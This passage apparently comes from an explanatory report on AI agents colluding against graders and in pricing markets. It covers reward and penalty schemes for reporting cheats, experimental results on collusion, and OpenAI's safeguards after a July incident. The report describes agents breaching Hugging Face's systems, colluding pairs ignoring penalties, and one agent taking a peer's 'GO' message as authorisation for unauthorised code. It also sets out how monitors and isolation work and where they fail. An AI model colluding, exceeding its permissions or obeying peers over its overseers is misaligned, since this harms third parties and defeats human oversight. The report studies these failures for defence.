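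An agent gains less by staying silent when another agent might report first. Suppose each of 200 other agents has an independent 1% chance of reporting. The cheat then goes unreported only 13% of the time, so silence is worth about 0.11 of a pass, and a much smaller reward is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Competition authorities use the same pressure when they offer leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. This pressure may be weaker among copies of one model, because if one copy would stay silent, the others probably would too.

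A reward for reporting also makes it profitable to invent cheats. Let $f$ be the chance that a false report earns the reward, and $F$ the penalty for a rejected report. False reports stop paying when

$$fR < (1-f)F, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{fR}{1-f}.$$

If a pass gives a reward of 1 and false reports carry no penalty, an agent whose false reports succeed with probability $f = 0.2$ expects 0.2 from each, twice its chance of passing honestly. A penalty above 0.25 for each detected false report makes the expected reward negative. But if the overseer checks only one report in ten and accepts the rest, $f$ is 0.9 even if every check is perfect, and the penalty has to exceed 9.

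Such penalties can also frighten off honest reporters. If the overseer wrongly rejects a true report with probability $m$, the reporter expects $(1-m)R - mF$. With the smallest penalty that deters false reports, this exceeds 0.8 only when

$$R > 0.8\,\frac{1-f}{1-f-m}.$$

For $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, the reward must exceed 1.28 passes and the penalty must exceed 0.32 passes. As $f + m$ approaches 1, the overseer accepts false reports nearly as often as true ones, and the required reward grows without limit. Improving the checks therefore helps more than raising the reward. The overseer could ask for proof, for instance by asking the reporter to get a separate copy of the grader to pass a blank answer.

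Two agents could still stage a report, with one cheating so that the other can expose it and collect the reward. To keep the pair from gaining, the overseer has to subtract at least as much from the cheater's score as it adds to the reporter's. An agent with an impossible task has no passing score to lose, so its score would have to be able to fall below zero.

These calculations assume that agents report to earn points, but agents may first need a way to report. Very few of the July agents considered alerting a human. According to METR's AI-assisted analysis, some of those few thought it wasn't their task and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." DeepMind's provers filed complaints without being promised a reward, but nobody was reading them. A channel that somebody reads would take less work to set up than a reward scheme and should come first.

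### Warnings and penalties in pricing markets

Garra tested three remedies in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same profit and undercutting prompts. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, which kept prices lower than GPT-4 had. Garra ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times for 300 rounds and averaged the prices over the last 50.

| Remedy | Competitive price | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Profit-prompt runs above competitive price |
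|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden penalty is based on an economic model by Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's eventual price, while a fixed fine does not. In each round, a program calculates a probability of detection $\phi_t$ from the average price. It multiplies this by the overcharge $X_{i,t}$ that firm $i$ has built up, and deducts the result from the profit that the agent sees:

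$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}.$$

The agents didn't know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they recognised a penalty. They may simply have noticed that high prices had become less profitable. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of the profit earned by agents with the profit prompt.

The warning brought the prices under the two prompts closer together, partly because prices rose under the undercutting prompt. With only seven runs for each prompt, this increase could be due to chance. The third seller lowered prices most, but some of that effect comes from ordinary competition from another shop. The third seller also pushed prices below the competitive level, which a regulator might not want.

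The hidden penalty depends on information a regulator would rarely have. Garra's program had access to the competitive price and could deduct a precise expected fine in every round, whereas a real authority has to estimate the overcharge and imposes fines only occasionally. The equivalent for a shared grader would be a penalty based on how far a score exceeds what honest work would have earned. A designer who knew the honest score for every agent could use it directly, without a penalty.

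Enforced rules also reduced collusion much more than written ones in *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied agents that chose how much to produce. The most severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs without rules, 40 of 90 with a written prohibition, and 5 of 90 when an enforcement system imposed sanctions. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes simulations in which collusion among Q-learning programs fell almost to zero as the penalty rose.

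Penalties were less reliable in the peer-checking game. Colluding pairs in *Sticky Collusion* mostly ignored an unexplained deduction. When the deduction came with an audit message naming the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell from 83% of episodes without a penalty to 19%. But DeepSeek still colluded in 82% of episodes and Gemini in 86%, down from 100% for both.

One possible reason is that Garra's pricing agents faced the penalty from the start, whereas the pairs in *Sticky Collusion* already had a history of successful collusion. Another is that the pricing agents could try slightly lower prices and see their profit improve, while a reviewer could only accept or reject. Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing Garra's penalty after the agents have settled on high prices.

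Threats in the instructions can misdirect agents, as ExploitGym's warning did in July. Retraining can change behaviour more thoroughly. *PROVE* showed this by rewarding agents for waiting for evidence, but only in one model and one game.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI first paused much of the work that could cause another incident. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Axios adds that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations.

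OpenAI described its longer-term changes in its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table separates the changes it had announced by 26 August from those it had tested.

| Measure | Status | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Required for high-risk code | Initial security assessments under way |
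| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Required for tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| Instructions and software from OpenAI's products | Already in products, but not used in the July runs | Can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Already in products, but not used in the July runs | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
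| Rewards for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Expanding | None reported |
| Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | In development | None reported |

OpenAI already had most of the measures with the clearest test results, but did not apply them to the July evaluations. All of those results come from OpenAI and are partly retrospective. OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it ran on past transcripts, so new misbehaviour may be harder to catch. None of the results measures whether agents would still pool their work against a grader.

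In June, staff traced an alert to the message board but let the run continue, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule may matter as much as the monitoring, though it will also interrupt some harmless work.

If every evaluation used the product safeguards, the results would no longer show the most that the models could do. Strong isolation lets evaluators keep measuring that maximum, but it has to withstand the abilities they are trying to measure.

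Training agents to distrust instructions from their peers addresses a weakness that was clear in July. One agent had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. But OpenAI also wants its agents to accept work from each other through its official tool, so they have to learn which agents may give them instructions, and that even those agents can't authorise an attack on another company.
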